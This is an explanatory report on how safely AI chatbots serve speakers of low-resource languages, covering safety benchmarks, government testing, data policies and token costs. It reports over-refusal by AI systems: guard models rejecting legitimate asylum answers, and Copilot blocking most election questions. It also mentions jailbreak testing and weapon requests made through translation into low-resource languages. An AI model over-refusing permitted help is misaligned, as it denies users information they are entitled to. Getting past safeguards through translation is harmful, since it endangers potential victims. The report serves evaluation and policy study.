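Taraaz's *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* (2025) contains the linguists' 655 evaluations of answers to 120 prompts, and states that the linguists did not always check the laws and organisations that a model named. Respond Crisis Translation gives no counts for the embassy or chest-pain examples, and it has an interest in showing that machines do badly because it provides human translation.

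The related test in Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* does give scores, though only for Farsi and English. The same three models answered 30 asylum scenarios in both languages. A Farsi speaker with experience of refugee issues rated each answer from 1 (harmful) to 5 (safe), and so did a guard model called FlowJudge:

| Model | Human score, English | Human score, Farsi | FlowJudge, English | FlowJudge, Farsi |
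|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.53 | 4.31 | 4.83 | 4.72 |
| GPT-4o | 3.93 | 3.66 | 4.16 | 4.56 |
| Mistral Small | 4.10 | 3.55 | 4.20 | 4.65 |

The human rater found all three models slightly worse in Farsi, but FlowJudge scored two of them better in Farsi. An aid organisation that relied on FlowJudge would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about where its users were at risk. However, there was only one human rater, and the gap for Gemini is small.

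Guard models can also block answers that asylum seekers need. Another guard, based on GPT-5-nano, rejected a Farsi answer about whether Croatian authorities could make someone unlock a phone, on the grounds that it helped people evade the law. But overall, over-blocking was no worse in Farsi than in English. When its policy was in English, the guard rejected 11 of Mistral Small's 30 English answers, all of which the human passed. It rejected seven of the Farsi answers, and the human rejected two.

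### People in crisis

Almost all the evidence on how models respond to suicide and self-harm is in English. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations in which clinicians wrote the user messages. Even in English, when a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one necessary step towards getting the person help 35.3% of the time. No comparable figure appears to exist for any low-resource language.

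To support someone in crisis, a model has to refuse to describe suicide methods, recognize distress that the person may express indirectly, calm the conversation and name a service the person can reach. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) quotes a description of the usual safeguard, which stops the conversation and refers the user to 988, the American crisis line, or another hotline. A translated reply that gives 988 to someone in Kano, Nigeria, would pass a simple refusal test without giving that person a number they can use.

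Developers have only begun to test these differences. *EMPATH* (2026) covers Mexican Spanish because crisis services, idioms and indirect expressions of distress differ from those in English, but Spanish is a high-resource language. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) tested a crisis detector only on English messages and acknowledged that this may limit its use in other languages. It also noted that language models "often transfer well across languages". The results in Hausa are a good reason to check that assumption before relying on such a detector in other languages.

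### Elections and conspiracy theories

The best evidence from a live product concerns elections, though none of the languages is low-resource. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, describe an AI Forensics audit that found Microsoft's Copilot blocked far more election questions in English than in German. In 2024, the auditors tested Copilot in ten European languages with 100 questions that a citizen might ask, putting each question twice. For the European Parliament election, Copilot blocked 93% of the English prompts and 23% of the Greek ones.

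These figures do not cover the answers Greek speakers received, so they cannot show whether those speakers were worse off. Blocking a prompt prevents Copilot from giving false information, but also from explaining how to vote. Google's Gemini blocked 98% of election prompts. ChatGPT blocked very few and wrongly claimed, among other things, that no EU country has compulsory voting in these elections.

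Three months later the researchers retested Copilot in English, Polish, Dutch and Romanian. Its blocking rate had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish, and was now roughly 30% in all four languages. Microsoft had almost closed the gap between languages by removing most of the blocking in English, so if blocking was the right safeguard, nobody was better protected.

FitzGerald's *Do generative AI chatbots keep us safe from conspiracy theories?* reports early findings from another test of finished products. FitzGerald and colleagues put fifteen questions about conspiracy theories to ChatGPT, Meta AI, Grok and DeepSeek in nine languages. In the languages with fewer resources, the chatbots more often encouraged the user to explore the theory. They also mixed English into Irish and Russian into Ukrainian. FitzGerald gives no figures, and Irish is probably the only one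 of the nine in the low tier, so the size of the effect in low-resource languages is unknown.

### From bad answers to injuries

A bad answer may do more damage to someone who has no other source to check it against. *Between Help and Harm* notes that sub-Saharan Africa has less than one psychiatrist per 500,000 people, and that chatbots often fill the gap where professionals are scarce. A Hausa speaker may also find few reliable web pages in Hausa.

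Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot gives dangerous answers to 2 in every 100 medical questions in both English and Hausa. If English speakers catch 80% of those answers by checking elsewhere and Hausa speakers catch 40%, English speakers will miss 0.4 dangerous answers per 100 questions and Hausa speakers will miss 1.2. Hausa speakers then face three times the risk, even though the chatbot gives dangerous answers at the same rate in both languages.

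People with few other sources may be hurt more by a chatbot's errors, but they also gain the most from its correct answers, so a chatbot that is usually right could still leave them better off. They may also catch some errors using knowledge that is not online, such as what people in Inuwa-Dutse's survey knew about rat poison. No study appears to have measured whether speakers of low-resource languages catch fewer errors or suffer more from them. Most audits examine only the model's output. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026), which compared English and Chinese, did not test whether users notice, trust or act on unsuitable answers.

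Documenting an injury requires more than recording a bad answer. *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT and then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate and stayed for three weeks. His bromide level was more than 200 times the top of the normal range. This account identifies a user, a chatbot, an action and a medical result, while none of the studies in Hausa, Pashto or the Indian languages has all four.

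Respond Crisis Translation's account of asylum claims comes closest to documenting harm. The organisation, which helps people appeal, reports that authorities often reject applicants because machine translation has introduced inconsistencies into their documents. However, it gives no number of cases, and the errors come from translation tools, not necessarily from chatbots.

As of late 2026, no public record appears to break down chatbot-related injuries by the language of the conversation. This absence is weak evidence that few injuries have occurred, because the barriers that keep people from complaining to a company can also keep them from reporting an injury. In a district with few doctors, it is also less likely that anyone would connect an injury to a chatbot.

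## Who tests models in these languages, and what obliges them to?

Developers, academic researchers and government institutes test language models for safety, but they publish few results for low-resource languages. For example, Anthropic tests its models' general knowledge in Yoruba and Igbo, but the safety results it published in September 2026 cover neither language. International commitments signed in New Delhi in February 2026 address the shortage of tests, but they are voluntary.

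### More languages for exams than for safety

Developers usually describe their tests in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, covers both knowledge and safety:

| Test | What it measures | Number of languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global-MMLU | Answers to exam questions | 42 | Yoruba, Igbo, Chichewa and others |
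| MILU | Knowledge, including knowledge of Indian culture | 11 | Bengali and others |
| Single harmful and harmless requests | Whether the model avoids helping with harm and still answers harmless requests | 7 | None |

The seven languages in the safety test are Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. By share of Common Crawl, Arabic, Hindi and Korean are medium-resource and the other four are high-resource. MILU covers ten Indian languages, but the safety test includes only one of them, Hindi. Anthropic therefore tests its model's knowledge in Odia and Telugu but does not publish how the model responds to dangerous requests in either language.

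The requests cover 16 subjects, such as violence and illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 avoided giving harmful help in 94.67% of its replies through the API and in 99.53% on claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. It refused none of the harmless requests through the API and 0.34% on claude.ai. These results don't include the effects of the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds in its products.

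Each figure combines all seven languages, so it could hide a low score in one of them. If every language had the same number of requests, the claude.ai average of 99.53% would mean that no language scored below 96.7%. Under the same assumption, one language could have scored as low as 62.7% on the API if the other six scored 100%.

The seven languages probably score about the same. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of part of the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, lists the same seven and reports "minimal differences" between them. This is reassuring for speakers of Hindi and Korean, but it may not extend to languages such as Hausa or Khmer, which have far less digital text than any of the seven.

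Anthropic also simulated longer conversations about suicide and self-harm. Fable 5.1 responded appropriately throughout 60% of them on the API and 94% on claude.ai. The results tables for these conversations do not list any languages. A charity building a Hausa counselling service on the API would need to know whether safety instructions improve the model's replies as much in Hausa as in English, and which of the two languages to write those instructions in.

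Anthropic may run tests that it does not publish, and its choice of languages may have changed since September. It released Claude Opus 5.5 later that month (Anthropic, Transparency Hub model summaries, 2026) and Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5.1, in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Yong and colleagues' count of system reports covers more of the industry, but it dates from May 2025, so it omits the models that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Chinese developers have released since. They also observed that developers mostly run adversarial tests in languages they used in the later stages of training. If safety training leaves out a language, testing will probably leave it out too, so the developer is unlikely to discover the resulting weakness.

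### What academic researchers study

Outside researchers could fill this gap, but most of them also work on English. Yong and colleagues searched the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which publishes much of the research on language technology, for papers whose abstracts contained "safe" or "safety". They discarded the 28% that were not about the safety of language models. In 2020 there were five more papers on English alone than on all other languages and combinations of languages, and by 2024 the difference had grown to 83.

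Safety papers that include a low-resource language usually cover it alongside many others. Swahili and Telugu appear mostly in large comparisons, and Afrikaans appears in a single paper that covers about 30 languages. A paper that broad has little space to examine how people phrase a threat in Afrikaans or which harms worry its speakers. English, by contrast, is usually studied alone, and 50.6% of English-only papers never name the language they studied.

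The search probably missed some relevant work, because a paper on hate speech in Amharic, for instance, might use neither "safe" nor "safety" in its abstract. A later and broader review, *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026), examined 37 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or texts) published between 2019 and 2026. Of these, 27 measure safety and 10 measure general abilities such as reading and reasoning.

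Only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten ability benchmarks. These counts suggest the same imbalance as in Anthropic's card, but the ten ability benchmarks are not a representative sample of all ability tests, which weakens the comparison. The reviewers included them as examples of method, and many come from projects devoted to African or Indian languages.

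Mustafa and Wu gave each benchmark 0, 1 or 2 points on nine dimensions:

| Dimension | What earns 2 points | Average, safety benchmarks | Average, ability benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native data | Native speakers wrote most of the material, or it comes from native-language sources | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| Dialect and language mixing | The test deliberately varies dialect or mixes languages | 0.44 | 0.20 |
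| Scarce text | The method is designed to cope with a shortage of text | 1.33 | 1.70 |
| Cultural adaptation | The design starts from the local culture | 0.96 | 1.30 |
| Local harms | The categories of harm come from the community | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Community validation | Speakers take part throughout | 0.78 | 1.20 |
| Separate results | Every language has its own results and analysis | 1.44 | 1.80 |
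| Over-refusal | The test measures how often a system rejects harmless text | 0.93 | – |
| Practical use | The benchmark runs in a working service | 0.78 | – |

The 27 safety benchmarks have their lowest average score for dialect and language mixing. Eighteen scored zero because they test only the standard written form of each language. Many people in Lagos or Mumbai switch between English and another language within a sentence, so a model could do well on these benchmarks and still misread their ordinary messages. Two of the three benchmarks with full marks here come from Singapore, where many people speak Singlish.

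Mustafa and Wu conclude that researchers collect native data for low-resource languages more often when they test abilities than when they test safety. Their scores don't clearly support this, since the average for native data is slightly higher among the safety benchmarks. The review does show that the ability benchmarks in its sample cover low-resource languages more often than the safety benchmarks do.

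Small differences between the averages mean little. One author scored all 37 benchmarks, and the other independently rescored twelve. They gave the same score 51% of the time and were within one point 92% of the time. Agreement was particularly low on native data, with a kappa of 0.21. They later tightened the definitions and revised some scores. The finding about dialects is more secure because it is based on many scores of zero.

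The review also gives an example of why separate results for each language matter. The guard model WildGuard had an F1 score of 78.89% in Singlish but 2.32% in Tamil, which is also widely spoken in Singapore. The average, about 41%, greatly understates how well the model works in Singlish and hides that it hardly works in Tamil.

Many languages have no safety benchmark. Mustafa and Wu call this "evaluation scarcity" and distinguish it from a shortage of text, because a language can have either problem without the other. The languages of Central Asia and much of sub-Saharan Africa, along with the Indigenous languages of the Americas, are largely missing from the benchmarks they reviewed. Languages with better tests, such as Arabic, Indonesian and Bengali, tend to have institutions that paid for the tests.

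### Government institutes test ten languages

Several governments have set up institutes to test AI models, and these institutes can recruit native speakers more easily than a single university team. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

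They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin Chinese, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. The report describes the last three as lower-resourced. Farsi is in the medium tier by share of Common Crawl, so Telugu and Swahili are clearer examples of low-resource languages.

The exercise had four main steps:

1. The institutes chose up to 699 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. Some prompts were harmless.
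2. People and machines translated them into the other nine languages, and native speakers checked the translations. This produced more than 6,000 new prompts.
3. Singapore's institute ran the prompts through both models. A third model judged whether each reply was acceptable and whether it was a refusal.
4. The institutes' own annotators judged the replies again. Where they disagreed with the model judge, the published results use the human label.

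On average, 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, meaning both safe and relevant. Results in other languages tended to be slightly worse than in English, but Vij and colleagues report that every language was within about 10 to 15% of the English result.

A gap of that size can nearly double the share of unacceptable replies. If 88% of replies are acceptable in English and 78% in Swahili, the unacceptable share rises from 12% to 22%. Some of the extra failures might be irrelevant rather than dangerous, since the measure combines the two. Annotators found more invented or meaningless text in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili than in the other languages. One Telugu reply to a question about a family in Yokohama switched into English and included the claim that the actress Reese Witherspoon lives in Reykjavik.

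The models were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model replied acceptably to only about half of these prompts. Jailbreaks made up 251 of the 699 prompts, so the overall scores reflect deliberate attacks more than they would in a test built around ordinary use. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in other languages. One scored about 8 points below the best non-English result, and the other about 14 points below.

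The results for Swahili depended heavily on the model. In one category of harm, the two models' acceptability rates were 31 percentage points apart. But Vij and colleagues did not reveal which model produced which results, so a Kenyan business could not use them to choose between Mistral Large and Gemma 2.

The model judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in Swahili. A language's resource tier therefore did not predict how well the judge worked. Different institutes labelled different languages, so some of the variation may come from differences in how strict the annotators were. The most common disagreement was over replies that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, which the judge often accepted because of the warning.

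Even prompts that native speakers had checked did not always suit the place where the annotators lived. Canada's institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the replies from the perspective of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One copyright prompt involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so the supposed violation was legal there.

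Vij and colleagues present their results as indicative and put more weight on the method, which other institutes can reuse. They ran most tests once, had few annotators for most languages and used two models from 2024. The exercise shows that governments can organise tests in Telugu and Swahili, but it does not show how safe the leading models of late 2026 are in either language.

### Voluntary commitments and legal duties

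In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*. The brief covers multilingual testing for the risk that models help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or carry out serious cyberattacks. It acknowledges that developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and that when they do, they cover only "a handful of high-resource languages".

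The brief also describes the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, signed that February. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the signatories recognised the need to strengthen models' multilingual abilities and to develop evaluations for under-represented languages and cultures. But a promise this general would let each signatory decide which languages to test, when to test them and whether to publish the results. Five months after the signing, the Forum still described multilingual testing as limited.

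The brief also recommends three more specific practices for developers: reporting results separately for each language instead of combining them into one score, checking model judges in every language, and testing the bare model separately from the finished product. Anthropic partly follows the last recommendation, since its general safety tests compare the API with claude.ai, but they combine the results for all seven languages. The Forum wrote its advice for tests concerning weapons and cyberattacks, so Anthropic has not broken it by combining the results of a more general test, but the reason for reporting each language separately applies equally to both kinds of test.

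Laws could create a stronger obligation. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic names two sets of rules that apply to its models, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act. Its compliance framework for both describes how it assesses and reduces "systemic risk", meaning very large-scale risk. Anthropic does not present its choice of seven languages as a legal requirement, so the card is not evidence that either set of rules made the company test in Hindi or allows it to leave out Hausa.

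A duty to assess systemic risk would protect some people better than others. If an attacker could get instructions for a weapon by translating a request into Zulu, a developer assessing that risk would have good reason to test in Zulu, even if very few Zulu speakers used its product. This testing would protect the weapon's possible victims, who could live anywhere. The same duty might not lead the developer to check whether its chatbot gives a Hausa speaker sound advice about malaria, because a wrong answer to one patient is not a risk on that scale. Preventing that kind of harm would require a rule about the quality or safety of the product for its users.

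### Which languages should come first?

Developers cannot test everything in more than 7,000 languages, so the Frontier Model Forum proposes three tiers of languages. A small group would get full testing of what a model can do, additional languages would get basic testing, and low-resource languages would get a minimum level of safety and some research funding. The Forum recommends testing for jailbreaks in more languages, since an attacker can use a language that hardly any customers speak.

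Putting the languages with the most users first is reasonable if the aim is to prevent as many harmful replies as possible. Suppose one language has 50 million users and another has one million, and everyone sends one dangerous request a year. If 1% of those requests got a harmful reply in the larger language and 20% did in the smaller one, there would be 500,000 harmful replies in the larger and 200,000 in the smaller. Each user of the smaller language would face twenty times the risk, but a developer that could fix only one language would prevent more harm by choosing the larger.

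This argument is about where to fix problems, and it assumes the developer already knows the unsafe rate in each language. A developer that has never tested the smaller language does not know whether the unsafe rate there is 1% or 60%. Some low-resource languages also have many users. For example, at least a million people write to ChatGPT mainly in Burmese.

One of the Forum's criteria for full testing is the availability of resources in a language. This criterion makes testing easier, but the languages with the least text would tend to stay in the lowest tier. They would have few tests because they have little data, and the lack of tests would give developers less reason to collect more data. The other criteria, such as number of speakers and variety of scripts and language families, don't have this problem.

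Qualified testers are also scarce, especially for the most dangerous subjects. Testing whether a model helps with biological weapons in Amharic requires people who know both biology and Amharic. The Forum adds that export controls may restrict who can see the questions, and that each outside translator or translation service adds a risk of leaks. These are good reasons to expand such tests slowly. They apply much less to questions about self-harm, fraud or medicines, where a fluent speaker with some training and access to a specialist could do most of the testing.

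Basic tests of these subjects would not be very expensive. Lee and colleagues needed 10 to 25 minutes per task for Korean, and at that pace translating 500 harmful requests would take about 83 to 208 hours. Mustafa and Wu report that one project paid professionals $19 to $54 an hour to adapt prompts into 28 languages. At those rates, the translation would cost roughly $1,600 to $11,000 per language, and about twice that with 500 harmless requests added. Native speakers would also have to check the replies, and a language such as Igala may have so few professional translators that the work takes longer.

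A test of 500 requests would be enough to find a large problem. If a model gave harmful answers to 10 of them, its true rate of harmful answers to similar requests would probably be between 1% and 4%. If it gave 50 harmful answers, the range would be about 8% to 13%. The test would miss small gaps and harms specific to one community, but it would show whether a language needed closer study.

Finding native speakers to write new material is harder but still possible. Thirty Bengali speakers wrote the 3,000 items in BengaliMoralBench, and 110 Arabic speakers from eight countries contributed 12,000 prompts to the AraSafe benchmark. Using native speakers does not guarantee quality, however. About two thirds of the AraSafe contributors, for example, came from Egypt. AfriHate, which covers hate speech in 15 African languages, needed more than 20 institutions and outside funding. Developers already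 pay people to rate their models' answers and could pay for this kind of work too.

The last argument for testing mainly in English is that safety carries over to other languages, but whether it does depends on the model and the language. Most leading models tested in late 2025 were about as safe in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese as in high-resource languages, which gives the argument some support. Small open-weight models often do much worse, and the two models in the joint exercise differed by as much as 31 points in Swahili. A developer that relies on safety carrying over has to check that it does, and results in French or Korean are poor evidence of safety in Khmer.

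Developers could also spread their existing tests across more languages. If the seven languages in Anthropic's safety test still give nearly the same results, testing in two or three of them would probably reveal a general decline in a new model. Fable 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on harmful requests, mostly because of its answers about illegal drugs, and a weakness in one subject may well appear in most of the seven languages. Anthropic could use the time it saved to test Yoruba, Amharic or Burmese, perhaps choosing different low-resource languages for each new model. But it might miss a problem that appeared only in a language it skipped, such as Russian.

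The Forum's proposed minimum level of safety for low-resource languages would also require a separate score for each language. Yong and colleagues show why with a comparison of older models in ten languages. ChatGPT had the highest average score for harmless answers, at 85.6, ahead of Google's PaLM-2 at 82.2. But ChatGPT's lowest score was 62.6, in Bengali, while PaLM-2 never scored below 70.1. A business that chose ChatGPT for its higher average would have given its Bengali-speaking users a model that scored 15.5 points lower than PaLM-2 in their language.

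## Who gains and who pays when protection is weaker?

AI companies gain users, conversation data and some revenue from speakers of low-resource languages, but there is much less evidence that they profit from protecting these speakers less well. A developer probably saves little money by not testing in Hausa or Khmer, and may lose money on many of the people who write in such languages. Bad advice mostly harms the speakers themselves, while a dangerous answer that an attacker obtains in Zulu can harm anyone in the world.

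### What companies do with conversations

Companies may be able to use every message sent to their chatbots, and text in these languages is scarce. Onuoha and colleagues found that safety datasets lacked natively written Hausa material on self-harm, and real conversations could fill gaps like this.

This table compares what four companies do with individual users' chats, based on OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* and an announcement by Meta (2025):

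| Product | What the company uses chats for | How long it keeps them | Differences between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Training, unless the user opts out | Saved chats stay in the user's history; temporary ones last up to 30 days | None listed |
| Gemini | Training, while a setting called Keep Activity is on | 18 months by default, but up to three years if a human reviewer has read the chat | Some users have extra rights under privacy laws such as the EU's |
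| Claude | Training, if the user allows it | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | None listed |
| Meta AI | Choosing which posts and advertisements to show | Not stated | "Most regions" only |

Defaults matter because many people never change them. In 2024 Google turned on saving of Gemini activity by default for adults. Deleting a chat does not remove it if a reviewer has already read it. Anthropic made existing users choose in a pop-up window, although Heise's *Opt-out required* said users had to object to the change.

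For individuals, paying makes little difference to whether a company trains on their data. ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers have the same default as free users, and Anthropic gives its free and paying users the same choice. Organisations get better terms. OpenAI does not train on data from its business, education or API products by default, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. An Indian student with a university licence may therefore have more privacy than a neighbour who pays for ChatGPT herself.

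Payment matters more for software developers who use Google's API. Under the May 2024 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, the company could use prompts and replies from the free service to improve its products, and human reviewers could read them. It did not use paying customers' data this way. Developers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom got the paid terms even when they used the free service, an exception that Google kept in a 2025 version. Google could therefore have used messages sent to a Yoruba chatbot that a charity in Lagos built on the free service to improve its products, but not messages sent to a similar chatbot built by a charity in Lisbon.

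Meta also distinguishes between countries. *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* (Naidu, 2026) tracked changes to companies' policies and found that Meta has used conversations with its assistant to choose advertisements since December 2025, except in the EU, the UK and South Korea. Users elsewhere cannot opt out. Meta says it does not use conversations about subjects such as health or religion for advertising, and it keeps WhatsApp chats separate unless the user has linked the accounts.

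These differences depend on the law where a person lives rather than the language they write in. A Hausa speaker in London is exempt from Meta's policy, but a Hausa speaker in Kano is not, and neither is an English speaker in Chicago. The terms allow companies to take data from speakers of low-resource languages, but they are not evidence that companies take more from these speakers than from Americans.

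Nobody outside the companies knows how much these conversations are worth. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores AI developers on what they disclose, Anthropic does not publish the mix of languages in its training data. A million Yoruba conversations might greatly improve a model's Yoruba but add almost nothing to the developer's revenue. Yoruba speakers could also benefit, since training on their messages is one way to give them a better and safer chatbot.

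### Language work and who owns the results

Developers also need people to translate prompts, judge replies and write examples in these languages. Okolo and Tano (2024) report in *Closing the gap* that workers in the global South who label data for AI often have low pay and poor conditions. However, many of them work in English or another dominant language instead of their own, and some rely on Google Translate. Their pay is therefore weak evidence of what companies pay for work in Hausa or Khmer.

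Mustafa and Wu report rates of $19 to $54 an hour for adapting prompts, which would be good pay in most of the world, but those rates come from a single project, and ordinary annotation may pay much less. Anthropic publishes wellbeing standards for the companies that supply its data workers, but Stanford CRFM gave it no credit for disclosing what those workers earn or where they live. Pay is also hard to predict from supply and demand, because few people can judge a medical answer in Igala, which should raise their pay, but few companies want to buy that skill, which should lower it.

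Companies can also use datasets that communities built for themselves. Okolo and Tano warn that open licences such as Creative Commons may let a company make money from a dataset without benefiting the people who created it. Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024), several of whom work at Google, raise similar concerns about consent and control in *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models*. They object to treating language as a raw material for companies to mine. Neither paper measures how much money any company has made from a community's data.

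Some communities have kept control of their data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected recordings of Māori speech and used them to build its own speech recognition. Its licence for sharing data, named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori idea of guardianship, requires projects that use the data to benefit Māori. Google and Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, jointly collected recordings of African American English, but Howard owns and manages the dataset.

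These arrangements show that a developer can work with a community without taking ownership of what its members contribute. But a restrictive licence can also keep out researchers who want to build a guard model, and a developer that dislikes the terms can ignore the language. Licences do little to protect text that is already on the public web, where developers' crawlers can collect it.

### Paying more for the same sentence

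Businesses that use a model through an API usually pay per token, and models split some languages into many more tokens than others. Researchers measure the difference with a ratio:

cost ratio = tokens needed in the language / tokens needed for the same text in English

A ratio of 2 means that a text costs twice as much as its English equivalent at the same price per token. Models can also take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so a conversation in that language can include only half as much text as one in English.

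Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, calculated these ratios from 2,009 professionally translated sentences in the languages of India. They imagined a customer-service chatbot that handles 100,000 chats a month, each with 800 tokens of input and 400 of output if the conversation is in English. On GPT-5 mini, for which OpenAI was charging $0.25 per million input tokens and $2.00 per million output tokens in November 2026, the English bill works out as follows:

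1. Input: 100,000 × 800 = 80 million tokens, which cost $20.
2. Output: 100,000 × 400 = 40 million tokens, which cost $80.
3. Total: $100 a month.

Odia, the main language of the Indian state of Odisha, has a ratio of 5.01 with this tokenizer (the part of the system that splits the text), so the same service would cost about $501 in Odia. It would cost $172 in Bengali, which has a ratio of 1.72. A real business would see a smaller gap if part of every request was a fixed set of English instructions.

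The gap between languages has narrowed since 2023, but very unevenly. The next table compares the tokenizer OpenAI used for GPT-4 with the one it introduced for GPT-4o in 2024 and still used for GPT-5. The figures for African languages come from *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026), which used translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The last column shows the share of the surcharge over English that has disappeared.

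| Language | GPT-4 tokenizer | GPT-4o and GPT-5 tokenizer | Surcharge removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 85% |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 85% |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 65% |
| Swahili | 1.98 | 1.42 | 57% |
| Hausa | 2.96 | 2.15 | 41% |
| Yoruba | 4.63 | 3.14 | 41% |
| Amharic | 9.99 | 6.76 | 36% |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | None (it rose) |

The two studies used different texts, but their results match closely where they overlap. With the newer tokenizer, Câmara's ratios for Hindi and Bengali were 1.53 and 1.69. Neither study covers GPT-6, so the current gap could be smaller.

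Script explains part of the pattern. Churchill and Skiena's *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that small languages written in Latin letters often had low ratios, while those in other scripts had high ones. But Yoruba uses Latin letters and still costs three times as much as English, probably in part because of its tone marks and dotted letters.

A high ratio is also partly a result of how a developer builds its tokenizer. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, compared tokenizers from current models and got ratios for Khmer that ranged from 2.43 with Google's Gemma 3 to 14.32 with Mistral's. Sarvam AI, an Indian company, has a tokenizer with a ratio of 1.43 for Odia and 1.81 for Santali. (Arimbur, Câmara and Serval are all developing tokenizers of their own and have an interest in showing that existing ones are poor, but anyone can repeat most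 of their counts with public software.)

The surcharge is the closest thing here to a measurable transfer from speakers to a company, but it is not all profit, because the developer has to process the extra tokens. If the developer kept 20% of every bill as profit, it would make $20 a month from the English chatbot and about $100 from the Odia one for the same conversations. If it barely covers its costs, the extra money pays for electricity and chips, and nobody gains from the inefficiency.

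People who use ChatGPT directly don't pay per token. A subscriber in Odisha pays the same monthly fee as one in Delhi, so OpenAI bears the cost of the extra tokens in her messages unless it passes it on through usage limits. The surcharge mainly affects the businesses, charities and public services that build chatbots for other people.

Higher token costs may also affect safety indirectly. An organisation with a fixed budget that is billed $501 instead of $100 has a reason to switch to a cheaper model, and small open-weight models have shown some of the widest gaps in protection. A cheaper model may also use more tokens for the same text. Roy, Roy and Patel's *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found a token ratio of 1.56 for Bengali with GPT-4o but about 4.5 with Qwen2.5 and a Mistral model. An organisation that ran one of these on its own computers would avoid API fees but need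 more memory for every conversation. Prices per token also differ so much that the choice of provider can affect the bill more than the token ratio does. Arimbur and colleagues estimate that the Odia chatbot would cost only about $54 a month on Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model, though they did not compare the quality of the answers.

### What companies gain, and whether it pays

The best-documented gains are users and revenue in India, though the figures cover the whole country and aren't broken down by language. OpenAI gave Indians a free year of ChatGPT Go from November 2025. That year is now ending, and Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026) reports that accounts renew at 399 rupees (about $4) a month unless users cancel. Kanchwala, in *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99*, reports that some users who try to cancel are offered three months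 at 99 rupees a month. Google, through the phone company Jio, gave Jio subscribers 18 free months of its AI Pro plan, worth 35,100 rupees. Bordoloi (2025), in *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft*, interprets these offers as a contest for the next billion users.

Advertising is another source of revenue. The news agency IANS linked OpenAI's launch of ads in India to its plan to sell shares to the public. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads To India* reports that only people on the Free and Go plans see the ads, and that OpenAI says advertisers cannot read their chats. The advertising revenue therefore depends on the users who pay OpenAI least.

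Foreign companies' AI earnings in India are still modest. The newspaper Punjabi Jagran (2026) put them at about 10 billion rupees from 100 million users. That is 100 rupees per user, roughly a dollar, or a quarter of one month's ChatGPT Go subscription. Free users who write in Odia probably bring in less than average because few advertisers are likely to target them. Their messages also cost more to process, so OpenAI may well lose money on them.

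A company that loses money today may still be gaining market position. Someone who has used ChatGPT for a year may stay when the price rises, and local competitors may have closed by then. Okolo and Tano describe investors putting less money into small companies working on African and other under-served languages, in the mistaken belief that big companies' multilingual products have made them redundant. If they are right, speakers of these languages lose possible alternatives as well as money. However, Okolo and Tano give no figures, and Sarvam's success with Indian languages suggests that local companies can still compete.

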